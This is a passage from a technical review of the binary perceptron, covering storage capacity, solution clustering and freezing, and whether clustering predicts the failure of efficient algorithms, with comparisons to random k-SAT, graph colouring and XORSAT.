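# Solution clustering and the limits of efficient algorithms for finding and recovering binary neural-network weights

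## The binary perceptron and the questions asked of it

A perceptron is a single artificial neuron. It multiplies each number in its input by a weight, adds the products, and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. In the binary perceptron, also called the Ising perceptron, every weight is either +1 or −1. Training it means choosing these signs so that it gives the correct output for each example in a given list. With N weights there are 2^N choices, and the weights can't be adjusted gradually, as real-valued weights can, because the smallest possible change flips the sign of a weight.

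Physicists took up the model in the 1980s. *Storage capacity of memory networks with binary couplings* (Krauth and Mézard, 1989) gives two reasons for studying one-bit weights. A practical device cannot store its weights to infinite precision, and one-bit weights make it possible to compare the information a network holds with the information needed to specify the network. Probabilists and computer scientists later studied the binary perceptron as a random constraint satisfaction problem, which has many randomly drawn conditions and, in this case, a yes-or-no variable for each weight. The model is simple enough for exact calculation and has become a test case for theories of when such problems are hard.

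### Patterns, margin and density

Write w₁, …, w_N for the weights. An input pattern x is a list of N independent draws from the standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and it comes with a label y, either +1 or −1. The neuron's response to the pattern is

h = (w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N) / √N.

Dividing by √N makes h again a standard Gaussian variable for any fixed weights, so its typical size doesn't grow with the network. The neuron classifies the pattern correctly when y·h is positive. A stricter version of the problem requires y·h to be at least κ, the margin. Krauth and Mézard had in mind a network that recalls stored memories, where a positive margin makes recall tolerant of errors in the input. An input that differs from a stored pattern in fewer than κ√N/2 bits still evolves back to that pattern.

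An instance of the problem has M patterns, and the ratio α = M/N is the constraint density. The two standard versions are:

- the asymmetric binary perceptron (ABP): find w with h ≥ κ for every pattern;
- the symmetric binary perceptron (SBP): find w with −κ ≤ h ≤ κ for every pattern.

The ABP is written without labels because random labels can be dropped. Multiplying a Gaussian pattern by its label gives another Gaussian pattern, with label +1. Aubin, Perkins and Zdeborová (2019) later proposed the SBP in *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons* because −w solves it whenever w does, and this symmetry makes the mathematics far more tractable. The SBP is a little odd as a neuron. It is more natural to see it as a balancing problem, where the task is to split N items into two groups with nearly equal totals on each of M measured attributes.

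### Two sources of labels, three tasks

In the storage problem, each label is set by a coin flip, so the neuron can only memorise the labels, and any weights that fit them count as a solution. In the teacher-student problem, a second binary perceptron with hidden weights w*, the teacher, supplies the labels. At zero margin, w* is then a solution at every density, and one can ask how well a student generalises to new inputs. Malatesta, Passalacqua and Zecchina (2026), in *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks*, give the standard formula. If r is the average of w_i·w*_i over all the weights, student and teacher disagree on a new Gaussian input with probability arccos(r)/π. A student with 95 per cent of the teacher's signs has r = 0.9 and still errs on about 14 per cent of new inputs.

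Probabilists call a problem planted when the solution is chosen first and constraints consistent with it are then drawn. The teacher-student problem is an example.

Questions about the binary perceptron differ in the task as well as in the source of the labels. *Search* means producing any one solution, *sampling* means producing a solution drawn evenly, or nearly so, from the set of all solutions, and *recovery* means identifying the teacher's weights. An algorithm can be good at search but useless for sampling, for instance if it only finds solutions from an exponentially small minority. It can also fit all of a teacher's labels without coming close to the teacher's weights, which is why Malatesta and his co-authors distinguish optimisation from inference even when the labels come from a teacher. Search and recovery become the same task only above a constraint density of about 1.245, the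 value given in *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), where the teacher is typically the only solution.

### Distance, clusters and thresholds

The Hamming distance d between two weight vectors is the number of positions in which they differ. Physicists tend to use the overlap q = 1 − 2d/N instead, which is 1 for identical vectors, 0 for vectors that agree on half their entries (as two random ones roughly do) and −1 for opposite vectors. If an instance has Z solutions, their entropy per weight is (1/N) ln Z. In a network of 1,000 weights, an entropy of 0.3 means e^300 (about 10^130) solutions, a tiny fraction of the 2^1000 (about 10^301) candidates.

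A cluster is a set of solutions connected to each other through steps of a few flips each, and separated from all other solutions by a number of flips proportional to N. The clustering threshold is the density at which typical solutions split into exponentially many clusters. Freezing means that a positive fraction of the weights have the same value in every solution of a typical cluster. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong and Li, 2026) proves that both versions of the binary perceptron show the extreme case of freezing, in which almost every solution is a cluster by itself at every positive density.

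All of these thresholds are defined in the limit where N and M grow together at fixed α. An event happens "with high probability" if its probability tends to 1 in this limit. The satisfiability threshold, or storage capacity, is the density below which a random storage instance has a solution with high probability and above which it has none. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of N, which excludes trying all 2^N sign patterns. It succeeds if it works on nearly all random instances. The algorithmic threshold is the density above which no efficient algorithm succeeds, though theorems usually state it for a particular class of algorithms instead.

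### Counting solutions on average

The quickest way to bound the capacity from above is the first-moment method, which computes the expected number of solutions. The probability that at least one solution exists cannot exceed this number.

Take the ABP at κ = 0. A fixed w satisfies one random pattern with probability 1/2, and the patterns are independent, so it satisfies all αN of them with probability 2^(−αN). There are 2^N candidates. The expected number of solutions is therefore

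E[Z] = 2^N · 2^(−αN) = 2^(N(1−α)).

If α exceeds 1 by any fixed amount, the expected number of solutions shrinks to zero exponentially fast, so with high probability there are none and the capacity is at most 1. Krauth and Mézard pointed out that information theory gives the same bound, because N one-bit weights cannot memorise more than N random one-bit labels.

For the SBP, the chance of passing one constraint is p = P(|g| ≤ κ), where g is a standard Gaussian variable. The expected number of solutions is 2^N·p^(αN), which grows with N only when α is below ln 2 / (−ln p). At κ = 1, p is about 0.683, so the bound is about 1.816.

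So far these are only upper bounds. A large average does not guarantee that a typical instance has any solutions, because a few rare instances with enormous numbers of them could account for it. To rule this out, Aubin and his co-authors computed the expected number of pairs of solutions. The contribution from pairs that agree on a fraction β of their weights has an exponential rate determined by the number of such pairs and the chance that both members satisfy every constraint. If pairs with β = 1/2 dominate, solutions behave as though they were unrelated, the average of Z² stays within a constant factor of the square of the average, and Z must be positive with a probability bounded away from zero. The other terms that could dominate are β = 1, where each solution is paired with itself, and β = 0, where it is paired with its mirror image. Those terms are smaller than the β = 1/2 term exactly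 when α is below ln 2 / (−ln p), so the upper bound is tight.

Aubin and his co-authors had to assume a property of the pair-counting function that they had checked only by plotting it, and their argument gave only a positive probability rather than one near 1. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Proof of the Contiguity Conjecture and Lognormal Limit for the Symmetric Perceptron*, removed both limitations, so 1.816 is the exact capacity of the SBP at κ = 1. Under the same assumption about the pair-counting function, Perkins and Xu (2021), in *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, showed that below capacity the entropy of a typical instance agrees with the first-moment value ln 2 + α ln p, which is about 0.311 per weight at κ = 1 and α = 1.

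### Why the same count fails for the asymmetric model

Solutions to the zero-margin ABP disappear at a density of about 0.833, well below 1. At α = 0.9 and N = 1,000 the expected number of solutions is 2^100, yet a typical large instance at that density has none.

Krauth and Mézard had a geometric picture that makes the discrepancy plausible. If the weights can lie anywhere on a sphere of radius √N, some fraction f of its surface satisfies every constraint. The 2^N sign vectors are scattered over the same sphere, so roughly 2^N·f of them should fall in that region. The average of f over all draws of the patterns is 2^(−αN), which reproduces the first-moment count. But the typical f is exponentially smaller, because the average is dominated by rare draws in which the patterns lean in a common direction, their half-spaces overlap unusually well, and the region is huge. Solutions should therefore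 disappear when the typical f falls to 2^(−N), which Krauth and Mézard located at α ≈ 0.85.

Altschuler and Tikhomirov (2024) turned this picture into a proof in *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron*. A theorem about the spherical problem shows that (1/N) ln f is typically at most −α + (1 − ln 2)/2, up to an error that vanishes as N grows. This bound drops below −ln 2 once α exceeds (1 + ln 2)/2, about 0.8466, so the capacity is at most 0.847. Krauth and Mézard attributed the remaining gap to the shape of the region, which is not completely random relative to the sign vectors.

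*Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (Huang, 2024) describes the same failure using the barycentre, which is the average of all the solution vectors. In the SBP, the barycentre is zero because the solutions w and −w cancel. In the ABP, each one-sided constraint tilts every solution towards its pattern, so the barycentre is a substantial distance from the origin and its position depends on the patterns. In rare cases the barycentre is displaced in a way that comes with disproportionately many solutions, and these cases dominate the expected number of solutions.

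### The value 0.833

Krauth and Mézard found the right value with the replica method. The method obtains the average of ln Z, which reflects typical instances, from averages of Zⁿ, which describe n copies of the weights facing the same patterns. It then takes n to zero, a step with no general justification. Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida had already applied the method to binary weights and got a capacity of 4/π, about 1.27, which cannot be right because it is above 1. Krauth and Mézard noticed that the entropy in that calculation turns negative at about 0.83, which is impossible for a model with finitely many configurations. They then found a more elaborate solution of the replica equations that allows the perceptron's solutions to form separate groups, and it placed the capacity exactly where the entropy reaches zero.

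In the notation of Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, the entropy per weight at zero margin is

G(α) = −ψ(1 − q)/2 + E[ln(2 cosh(√ψ·z))] + α·E[ln H(√(q/(1 − q))·z)],

where z is a standard Gaussian number, E the average over it, and H(t) the probability that such a number exceeds t. The quantity q is the overlap of two typical solutions. It satisfies q = E[tanh²(√ψ·z)], and a companion equation involving α fixes ψ. Setting q and ψ to zero turns G(α) into (1 − α) ln 2, the first-moment answer again. What the simple count leaves out is therefore the overlap that solutions have by virtue of leaning the same way. At capacity q is about 0.564, so two typical solutions still differ in some 22 per cent of their weights at the density where the last ones vanish. The solution set does not shrink down to a point.

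Proving the prediction took more than three decades. Ding and Sun proved that solutions exist below 0.833. They used an iterative algorithm, approximate message passing, to estimate the barycentre of the solutions, then counted only the solutions in a prescribed position relative to that estimate. This reduces the fluctuations that make the plain count unreliable. The restricted count can establish a lower bound but not an upper one, because the discarded vectors might include solutions. Huang proved that there are no solutions above 0.833 by fixing the approximate barycentre first, drawing patterns consistent with it, and showing that any event sufficiently unlikely in this artificial model is also unlikely in the real one.

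Both proofs relied on an unproved inequality about an explicit function, which had one variable in Ding and Sun's proof and two in Huang's. The only evidence for either inequality was ordinary numerical computation. *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (Shmalo, 2026) proved both with interval arithmetic, in which the computer tracks guaranteed error bounds through every step. Huang's inequality was the difficult one, because his function must stay at or below zero over an infinite plane, yet it equals zero at one point and approaches zero again far away. A change of coordinates mapped the plane to a bounded region that a computer could check. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex, did most of the work. The capacity of the ABP at zero margin lies between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600.

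### From existence to search

Solutions exist below the capacity, but the capacity does not show how to find them. Jo and Lee (2026), in *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron*, proved that an efficient algorithm finds zero-margin solutions at every density below 0.327. Solutions also exist between 0.327 and 0.833, but the guarantee does not cover that range.

One long-standing proposal is that the geometry of the solutions determines where efficient algorithms fail. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions*, recall two such conjectures from work on other constraint problems. The first held that a broad class of random-walk methods can sample solutions up to the clustering threshold but not beyond it. The second held that no polynomial-time algorithm can find even one solution beyond that threshold.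 Typical solutions of the binary perceptron are isolated at any density above zero, so the second conjecture, applied literally, would put the algorithmic threshold at zero. However, Jo and Lee's algorithm succeeds at densities well above zero. Does the density at which solutions cluster predict where algorithms fail?

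## Sparse constraint problems: where the clustering prediction came from and how it fared

The idea that clustering stops algorithms comes from problems in which each constraint involves only a few variables. One standard example is random k-satisfiability, or k-SAT. It has N variables, each true or false, and M = αN clauses. Each clause involves k variables and rules out one of the 2^k ways of setting them. For example, the 3-SAT clause "x₁ is true, or x₅ is false, or x₉ is true" rules out only the setting where x₁ is false, x₅ is true and x₉ is false. In random k-SAT, the variables in each clause and the setting it rules out are chosen at random. The other standard example is graph colouring, where each vertex of a random graph must be given one of q colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour.

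A random assignment satisfies a k-literal clause with probability 1 − 2^(−k), so the first-moment method puts the satisfiability threshold of 3-SAT at no more than 5.19 clauses per variable. The predicted threshold is lower, about 4.267. For large k, the first-moment bound is close to 2^k ln 2. In a 3-SAT formula with 4.2 clauses per variable, each variable appears in about 13 clauses on average, however large the formula is, whereas every constraint in the perceptron involves every weight.

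### Counting clusters with the cavity method

Physicists study these problems with the cavity method, which relies on their sparseness. A formula can be drawn as a network that links each variable to the clauses it appears in. Within any fixed distance of a typical variable, this network has no loops. The method removes one clause, works out how often each of its variables is true among the solutions of the remaining formula, and then puts the clause back. Belief propagation computes these probabilities by passing them from the outer edge of the network inwards. It is exact on a network with no loops, and accurate on a random formula as long as distant variables have almost no influence on each other.

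Clustering breaks that condition, because the values of distant variables then reveal which cluster a solution belongs to. Inside a single cluster distant variables are still nearly independent, so the belief propagation equations have a separate answer for each cluster, and the answers can be counted. Suppose that about e^(NΣ(s)) clusters have entropy s per variable. The function Σ(s) is the complexity. Montanari, Ricci-Tersenghi and Semerjian (2008), in *Clusters of solutions and replica symmetry breaking in random k-satisfiability*, obtain it by adding up the sizes of all clusters, each raised to a power m. The sum grows as e^(NΦ(m)), where

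Φ(m) = max over s of [Σ(s) + m·s],

and computing Φ for a range of m gives back Σ. At m = 1 every solution has equal weight. At m = 0 every cluster has equal weight, whatever its size.

The phases follow from Σ(s). Most solutions lie in clusters of the size s* that maximises Σ(s) + s. The clustering threshold is the density at which such a maximum first appears with Σ(s*) positive, so that exponentially many clusters share the solutions. Adding clauses lowers Σ(s*) until it reaches zero at the condensation threshold, where a few of the largest clusters hold almost all the solutions. Smaller clusters can still outnumber them exponentially. The formula becomes unsatisfiable when Σ(s) reaches zero even for the most numerous clusters. Freezing begins at some density above the clustering threshold, and that density depends on which clusters one considers.

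Krzakala, Montanari and colleagues computed the thresholds for k-SAT in *Gibbs states and the set of solutions of random constraint satisfaction problems* (2007). The table gives them in clauses per variable. The 3-SAT values and the more precise satisfiability values come from the compilation in *Algorithmic thresholds in combinatorial optimization depend on the time scaling* (Angelini, Avila-González and colleagues, 2025).

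| Problem | Clustering | Condensation | Satisfiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | 3.86 | 3.86 | 4.267 |
| 4-SAT | 9.38 | 9.547 | 9.931 |
| 5-SAT | 19.16 | 20.80 | 21.117 |
| 6-SAT | 36.53 | 43.08 | 43.4 |

In 3-SAT the clustering and condensation thresholds coincide, so a few large clusters dominate as soon as the solutions cluster. Graph colouring goes through the same sequence of thresholds. On random graphs where every vertex has the same number of neighbours, typical 6-colourings cluster at 18 neighbours per vertex and condense at 19, and no 6-colourings exist at 20.

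Estimates of where clustering begins were revised several times. *Statistical mechanics methods and phase transitions in optimization problems* put the split in 3-SAT near 4.0, and a later estimate was 3.92. For 4-SAT, calculations that gave every cluster equal weight found clusters from 8.297 onwards. Krzakala and his co-authors showed that between 8.297 and 9.38 these clusters hold only an exponentially small share of the solutions, while nearly all the rest form one connected mass. A solver that succeeded at 9.0 would therefore have counted as working beyond the clustering threshold when it was set at 8.297, but not now that it is set at 9.38.

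For large k, the same authors give a simple formula for the entropy of a typical cluster. At density ρ·2^k, it is about e^(−kρ) ln 2 per variable, out of a total of about ln 2 − ρ. In 10-SAT at ρ = 0.5, the total is 0.193 and a typical cluster's entropy is under 0.01, so almost all of the entropy comes from the number of clusters rather than the number of solutions within each one.

### Sampling and search

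The two predictions drawn from clustering, one about sampling and one about search, have fared very differently.

The sampling prediction is about Markov chains, which are random walks that change a few variables at a time and, if run for long enough, visit every solution equally often. To get from one cluster to another, such a walk has to pass through configurations whose combined probability is exponentially small. It therefore takes exponential time for the walk's position to stop depending on the cluster it started in. Krzakala and colleagues based their prediction on this reasoning, which has little bearing on search, because a walk that halts at the first solution it meets never has to cross between clusters.

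The prediction about search dates from 2002, when Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina developed the cavity approach to k-SAT and conjectured that clustering limits local search, which repairs an assignment by flipping one variable at a time. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan gave the idea its most influential form in *Algorithmic Barriers from Phase Transitions* (2008). They proved that the solutions of random k-SAT shatter at densities from (1 + ε_k)(2^k/k) ln k up to (1 − ε_k)2^k ln 2, where ε_k shrinks to zero as k grows. In their definition, shattered solutions fall into exponentially many regions, each with an exponentially small share of the total. Any two regions differ in a positive fraction of the variables, and every path between them passes through assignments that violate a number of clauses proportional to N.

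Colouring shows why the geometry changes where it does. In a typical q-colouring of a random graph with average degree d, a vertex has about d/q neighbours of any given colour, and the chance that it has none is about e^(−d/q). If d = (1 − ε)q ln q, this chance is q^(−(1−ε)), so around q^ε of the q colours are free for that vertex. One can recolour it and fix the few conflicts this causes. If d = (1 + ε)q ln q, the expected number of free colours is q^(−ε), which is below one. Changing one vertex then forces changes in its neighbours, then in theirs, until a positive fraction of the graph has a new colour. Simple greedy algorithms also stop finding colourings at d = q ln q, although colourings exist up to about 2q ln q.

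Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan proved the same kind of transition in k-SAT and in two-colouring of hypergraphs, whose edges can join more than two vertices. In all three problems, the transition occurs at the density where "all known algorithms stop". Their theorems are about geometry, and the connection with algorithms was a striking coincidence that they observed but did not prove. In 2008 the match was looser for k-SAT than for colouring. The best k-SAT algorithm with a proof reached only the order of 2^k/k, and only heuristic calculations suggested that another algorithm could gain the missing factor of ln k. Later authors, including Gong and colleagues, credit the 2008 paper with the prediction for every efficient algorithm.

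The theorems also don't cover the formulas that people most often test. By the authors' quick calculation, the interval of densities where the theorems apply is empty for k-SAT when k is below about 8, and for colouring when there are fewer than about 20 colours.

### Long clauses

For large k the search prediction has held up well. *A Better Algorithm for Random k-SAT* (Coja-Oghlan, 2009) soon supplied the missing algorithm, Fix. It starts by setting every variable to true, which leaves about one clause in 2^k unsatisfied. In each unsatisfied clause, it looks for a variable it can flip without breaking any other clause. If it finds none, it flips an arbitrary one. Fix finds solutions with high probability up to (1 − ε_k)2^k ln k/k clauses per variable, in time of order (N + M)^(3/2). The previous record was 1.817·2^k/k.

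Fix therefore succeeds up to the density scale at which the solutions shatter, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known to do asymptotically better. Satisfying assignments exist up to a density about k ln 2/ln k times greater, a factor that is 4.6 at k = 20 and grows with k.

Fix's guarantee matches the predicted onset of clustering only to leading order. Krzakala and his co-authors expand the clustering threshold as (2^k/k)(ln k + ln ln k + 1 + …). At k = 10, ln k is 2.30 and the next two terms add 1.83, so the guarantee and the threshold are far apart at any clause length used in practice.

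Bresler and Huang (2021), in *The Algorithmic Phase Transition of Random k-SAT for Low Degree Polynomials*, proved a limit from the other side. They consider algorithms that compute each variable's value as a polynomial in the entries of the formula. A result of at least 1 means true, a result of at most −1 means false, and anything in between counts as an error. If k is large enough, no polynomial of degree up to a constant times N/log N can reliably solve random k-SAT above

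κ*·2^k ln k/k, with κ* ≈ 4.911.

The constant is the minimum of β/(1 − βe^(−(β−1))) over β > 1, reached at β ≈ 3.51. The limit holds even if the algorithm is allowed to get a small fraction of the variables wrong and leave a tiny fraction of the clauses unsatisfied afterwards. The proof shows that certain arrangements of several solutions do not occur, and that any polynomial solving the problem would produce one.

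Low-degree polynomials can imitate the main phase of Fix, as well as belief propagation run for a bounded number of rounds. They find solutions up to a clause density of (1 − ε)2^k ln k/k, so the density at which they stop working is now known to within a factor of five. Bresler and Huang conjecture that the true constant is 1, but their method can't bring it below 1.716 without a new idea. The method also excludes only polynomials that almost never fail, which at constant degree means a failure probability below some fixed power of 1/N. The result is much stronger for local algorithms, which set each variable by looking at a bounded neighbourhood in the network. It rules out even a success probability of exp(−N^(1/3)), up to logarithmic factors.

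### Solver tests on short clauses

The search prediction failed on 3-SAT and 4-SAT. Coja-Oghlan had warned that it might, because changes in the solution set that occur at nearly the same density when k is 10 or more appear to occur at widely different densities when k is 3, 4 or 5.

In 2005, researchers generally believed that no local search could solve random 3-SAT in linear time above the clustering threshold, then estimated at 3.92 clauses per variable. Seitz, Alava and Orponen tested this belief in *Focused Local Search for Random 3-Satisfiability*, using methods that flip only variables in unsatisfied clauses. The best known of these, WalkSAT, picks an unsatisfied clause at random and flips a variable in it that breaks no other clause, if there is one. Otherwise, it flips a random variable in the clause with probability p, or the variable that breaks the fewest clauses with probability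 1 − p. On formulas with 100,000 variables and p = 0.57, the number of flips per variable stayed bounded even above 4.2 clauses per variable.

The results depend heavily on p. At p = 0.65, the linear regime ended before a density of 3.9, close enough to the supposed barrier to seem to confirm it. At p = 0.55 and density 4.20, the median number of flips per variable kept growing as the formulas grew from 10,000 to a million variables. At p = 0.57, it appeared to level off.

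A simpler method, focused Metropolis search, picks a random variable from a random unsatisfied clause and considers flipping it. It always accepts a flip that doesn't increase the number of unsatisfied clauses, and accepts one that adds u of them with probability η^u. With η = 0.36, it also ran in linear time beyond 4.20 clauses per variable. With η = 1, it accepts every flip and gets stuck from about 2.7. Seitz and colleagues thought the linear regime might extend to the satisfiability threshold, but their data were not enough to settle this.

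Message-passing solvers also found solutions at densities where the solutions are clustered. Survey propagation extends belief propagation by tracking how each variable's behaviour differs between clusters. It fixes the variables most strongly biased toward one value, simplifies the formula and repeats. In experiments cited by Coja-Oghlan, it solved 3-SAT up to about 4.2 clauses per variable. A later version by Raffaele Marino, Parisi and Federico Ricci-Tersenghi adds backtracking, so fixed variables can be released.

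The usual explanation for this success was that survey propagation takes clusters into account. Krzakala and his co-authors doubted it. Between clustering and condensation, a variable depends on distant variables taken together, but any few variables picked at random are almost independent of each other. A method that handles only a few variables at once should therefore still work in this range. Krzakala's group tested plain belief propagation on 4-SAT at density 9.5, between clustering at 9.38 and condensation at 9.547. The program estimated each variable's probability of being true, picked the most biased variable, set it to true with that probability and to false otherwise, simplified the formula and repeated these steps. About 40 per cent of the attempts found a solution, much the same as at 9.0, before clustering. At 9.7, beyond condensation, the method failed.

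If the estimated probabilities had been exact, this procedure would have drawn every solution with equal probability. So even for sampling, the clustering argument applies to walks that must travel between clusters, not to methods that build a solution one variable at a time.

### How the threshold moves with running time

Despite the results for focused searches, clustering may still stop Markov chains that satisfy detailed balance from finding solutions. Under detailed balance, each move and its reverse are equally frequent in the long run. Physicists' equilibrium calculations describe walks that meet this condition, but *A theory of non-equilibrium local search on random satisfaction problems* (2019) points out that the best local searches for satisfiability do not.

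Angelini and colleagues tested this with simulated annealing, which has no focusing. It proposes flips of any variable, accepts harmful flips with a probability set by a temperature, and gradually lowers the temperature to zero. They also varied how the running time grew with N, which earlier tests had mostly held fixed. One sweep attempts an average of one flip per variable, so it takes time proportional to N. A fixed number of sweeps therefore takes linear time, and N sweeps take quadratic time.

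Each threshold was located by choosing a rule for the running time, such as 8N², and measuring how often annealing succeeded at each density for several formula sizes. The success rate falls as density rises, more steeply for larger formulas. In 3-SAT the curves for different sizes all cross at one density. Below that density success becomes more likely as N grows, and above it less likely, so the crossing marks the threshold for that rule. In 4-SAT the crossings shift with formula size, and the cubic-time threshold is an extrapolation.

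| | 3-SAT | 4-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 3.86 | 9.38 |
| Condensation | 3.86 | 9.547 |
| Annealing, quadratic time | 4.025–4.045 | 9.15–9.4 |
| Annealing, cubic time | 4.110 | 9.665 |
| Focused Metropolis, linear time | about 4.2 | about 9.62 |
| Focused Metropolis, quadratic time | about 4.22 | about 9.7 |
| Satisfiability | 4.267 | 9.931 |

In the 4-SAT column, annealing gets past both the clustering and condensation thresholds when given cubic time, and quartic time brings no further gain. In quadratic time it stops around 9.15 to 9.4, depending on the constant in front of N², so an experimenter who tested only quadratic time could reasonably, but mistakenly, have reported that clustering stops it.

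A second method measured how quickly the fraction of violated clauses falls in formulas with N = 100,000 variables. At the threshold, the fraction falls as n^(−b), where n is the number of sweeps and b is about 0.42 for 3-SAT. A solution requires the fraction to drop below roughly 1/N, which takes N^(1/b) sweeps and a total time of about N^3.4. At higher densities the decline slows as the run continues, which suggests that no polynomial time is enough, though a finite run can't prove it. This method gives threshold estimates of 4.11 for 3-SAT, 9.60 for 4-SAT and 19.44 for 5-SAT. The 4-SAT estimate is slightly below the cubic-time estimate but still above the condensation threshold.

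Annealing finds solutions up to about 61 per cent of the way from the clustering threshold to the satisfiability threshold in 3-SAT, 40 per cent in 4-SAT and 14 per cent in 5-SAT, where it stops well before condensation. The trend is at least consistent with the theorems for large k, where the clustering threshold and the highest constraint density at which algorithms succeed have the same leading order.

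Angelini and her co-authors suggest that annealing slows down before it fails because the walk wanders across large flat regions with few exits, and that more running time helps it find the exits. In the standard picture, the obstacle is high barriers between clusters, which a walk can cross only by violating many clauses at once. They also ran a greedy version at zero temperature, which never accepts an increase in violated clauses and so cannot cross such barriers. On 3-SAT it still reached about 4.04, well past clustering, in little more than linear time, so barriers of that kind cannot be the obstacle there. On 4-SAT the greedy version stopped at 8.83, before clustering.

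These results are consistent with the prediction about sampling, because annealing does not sample solutions uniformly beyond the clustering threshold. The solutions it finds there may come from an unusually accessible minority.

### Frozen variables, locked problems and XORSAT

Freezing, rather than clustering, might be the barrier to search. The number of frozen variables in a cluster is proportional to N, so an algorithm that sets them one at a time, with a fixed chance of error at each, has an exponentially small probability of getting them all right. If only some clusters are frozen, the algorithm can end up in an unfrozen one. The revised proposal is therefore that search becomes hard when every cluster has frozen variables.

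Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan proved that from a density of about 2^k ln k/k onwards, nearly all variables are frozen in typical solutions, though not necessarily in every solution. Earlier work, including *Clustering of solutions in the random satisfiability problem* (Mézard, Mora and Zecchina, 2005), had established clustering or frozen variables by arguments that apply to all solutions, but those results hold only at densities of order 2^k. Achlioptas and Coja-Oghlan saw good reason to think that at lower densities such properties fail for some solutions. If so, there is a wide range of densities at large k where unfrozen solutions exist and no known efficient algorithm finds any. The freezing of all solutions could then be an upper limit on efficient algorithms, but it would not explain why the known ones already fail at lower densities.

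In locked problems, every solution is isolated, not only the typical ones. *Statistical Physics of Hard Optimization Problems* (Zdeborová, 2008) gives the example of 1-in-K satisfiability on networks where every variable appears in at least two clauses. Exactly one of the K entries in each clause must be true, so flipping one variable in a solution breaks every clause that contains it. Repairing each of those clauses takes another flip, which breaks at least one more clause, and the changes can stop only when they close a loop. Short loops are rare in a random network, so no solution has another one a few flips away. Zdeborová and Mézard proposed these problems as benchmarks because the best solvers of the time failed throughout the clustered phase, where the solutions are isolated points. For those solvers, this failure is good evidence for the freezing proposal.

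The clustering prediction is false as a claim about all efficient algorithms, and XORSAT is the counterexample. Each XORSAT constraint fixes whether the number of true variables among some k of them is odd or even. A variable that appears in only one constraint can always be set last to satisfy it, so both can be deleted. Repeating this until no more deletions are possible leaves a core, which is empty at low density. According to *On the cavity method for decimated random constraint satisfaction problems* (Ricci-Tersenghi and Semerjian, 2009), a core containing a positive fraction of the variables appears abruptly at the clustering threshold, and the solutions split into exponentially many clusters of equal size. Every core variable appears in at least two constraints, so changing one forces others to change, as in a locked problem, and the core is frozen within each cluster.

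Yet XORSAT is easy to solve, because its constraints are linear equations modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination solves them in about N³ steps at any density where solutions exist. Elimination also expresses some variables in terms of the others, so setting those others by coin flips samples every solution with equal probability. By contrast, a Markov chain that flips a few variables at a time stays in one cluster for an exponentially long time.

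Clustering and freezing therefore can't make a problem hard for every efficient algorithm, so any general claim that they cause hardness has to be restricted to specified algorithms. The binary perceptron is a severe test even for these restricted claims, because its typical solutions are isolated at every positive density, whereas k-SAT has a wide range of densities without clustering. Unlike in a locked problem, the structure of the perceptron's constraints does not force every solution to be isolated.

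## Calculations and proofs that typical solutions are isolated

The idea that typical perceptron solutions are isolated grew out of the capacity calculation. Krauth and Mézard allowed for errors by giving each weight vector a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), where E is the number of patterns it misclassifies and T is a temperature. Lowering T shifts the probability towards vectors with fewer errors, and at T = 0 only the vectors with the fewest errors have nonzero probability.

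Their replica solution sorts weight vectors into groups, with overlap q₀ between vectors in different groups and q₁ between vectors in the same group. The only grouped solution they found had q₁ = 1, so two vectors in the same group agree on all but a vanishing fraction of their weights. This solution appears at densities above 0.833. There, the entropy reaches zero at a positive T, and further cooling changes neither the entropy nor the number of errors. Physicists already knew such "total freezing" from the random energy model, in which every configuration has its own independent random energy.

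At densities below 0.833, where solutions exist, Krauth and Mézard found only the ordinary replica solution, with one overlap and no groups. Later authors nevertheless credit them with predicting frozen one-step replica symmetry breaking (frozen 1RSB) in that range. Under frozen 1RSB, nearly all solutions at every positive density lie in far-apart clusters whose entropy per weight is zero.

The two descriptions are compatible. In the cavity method, the total entropy is the complexity Σ plus the entropy s inside a typical cluster. If s is zero, all of the entropy comes from the number of clusters, and a calculation that ignores clusters gives the same total. Two solutions drawn at random almost never share a cluster, so a single overlap value describes nearly all pairs. The clusters become visible only at distances much shorter than the typical distance between solutions.

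### Counting solutions close to a solution

In *Entropy landscape of solutions in the binary perceptron problem*, Huang, Wong and Kabashima (2013) counted pairs of solutions that lie close together. Let d be the fraction of weights in which two solutions differ, and let e^(N·s(d)) be the number of pairs at that distance. At d = 0 each solution is paired with itself, so s(0) is the ordinary entropy. In the replica calculation, at any positive density, s initially falls with infinite slope as d increases from zero, whereas it would rise if typical solutions had large clusters around them. Very close pairs are therefore exponentially rarer than solutions, so most solutions can't belong to one.

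The affected range of distances is small. For densities below 0.5, the curve bends back at a distance of about 0.001 or less. Huang and colleagues checked the replica curves against message-passing computations on instances with 501 weights, and the two agreed. But the computations converge slowly at short distances, so the check is weakest where the isolation should appear.

A pair count can also make a typical solution look less isolated than it is, because a few solutions with many neighbours may account for most of the pairs. *Origin of the computational hardness for learning with binary synapses* (Huang and Kabashima, 2014) avoided this by choosing one solution uniformly at random and counting the others at each distance from it. The resulting entropy curve, called the Franz–Parisi potential, is zero at d = 0, where the only solution is the chosen one. It too falls from there with infinite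 slope, and a negative entropy means that there are no solutions at that distance. Reaching the nearest other solution therefore takes a number of flips proportional to N, and this number grows with the density. At low densities the dip below zero was too small to compute reliably, so the claim there depended on a formula for the slope. The whole calculation also assumed replica symmetry.

Huang and Kabashima concluded that isolation makes the problem computationally hard. Moving between solutions requires flipping a number of weights proportional to N, and local searches get trapped in configurations with a few errors, which vastly outnumber the solutions. This matched experiments in which local searches slowed as the density rose, and the highest density they reached fell as N grew. Huang and Kabashima expected that large networks would require exponential time at any fixed density, and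 that even message-passing solvers would struggle increasingly.

Their geometric claim was correct, but this conclusion was wrong, because Jo and Lee's efficient algorithm is guaranteed to work at positive densities in the same limit of large N.

### Why dense constraints isolate solutions

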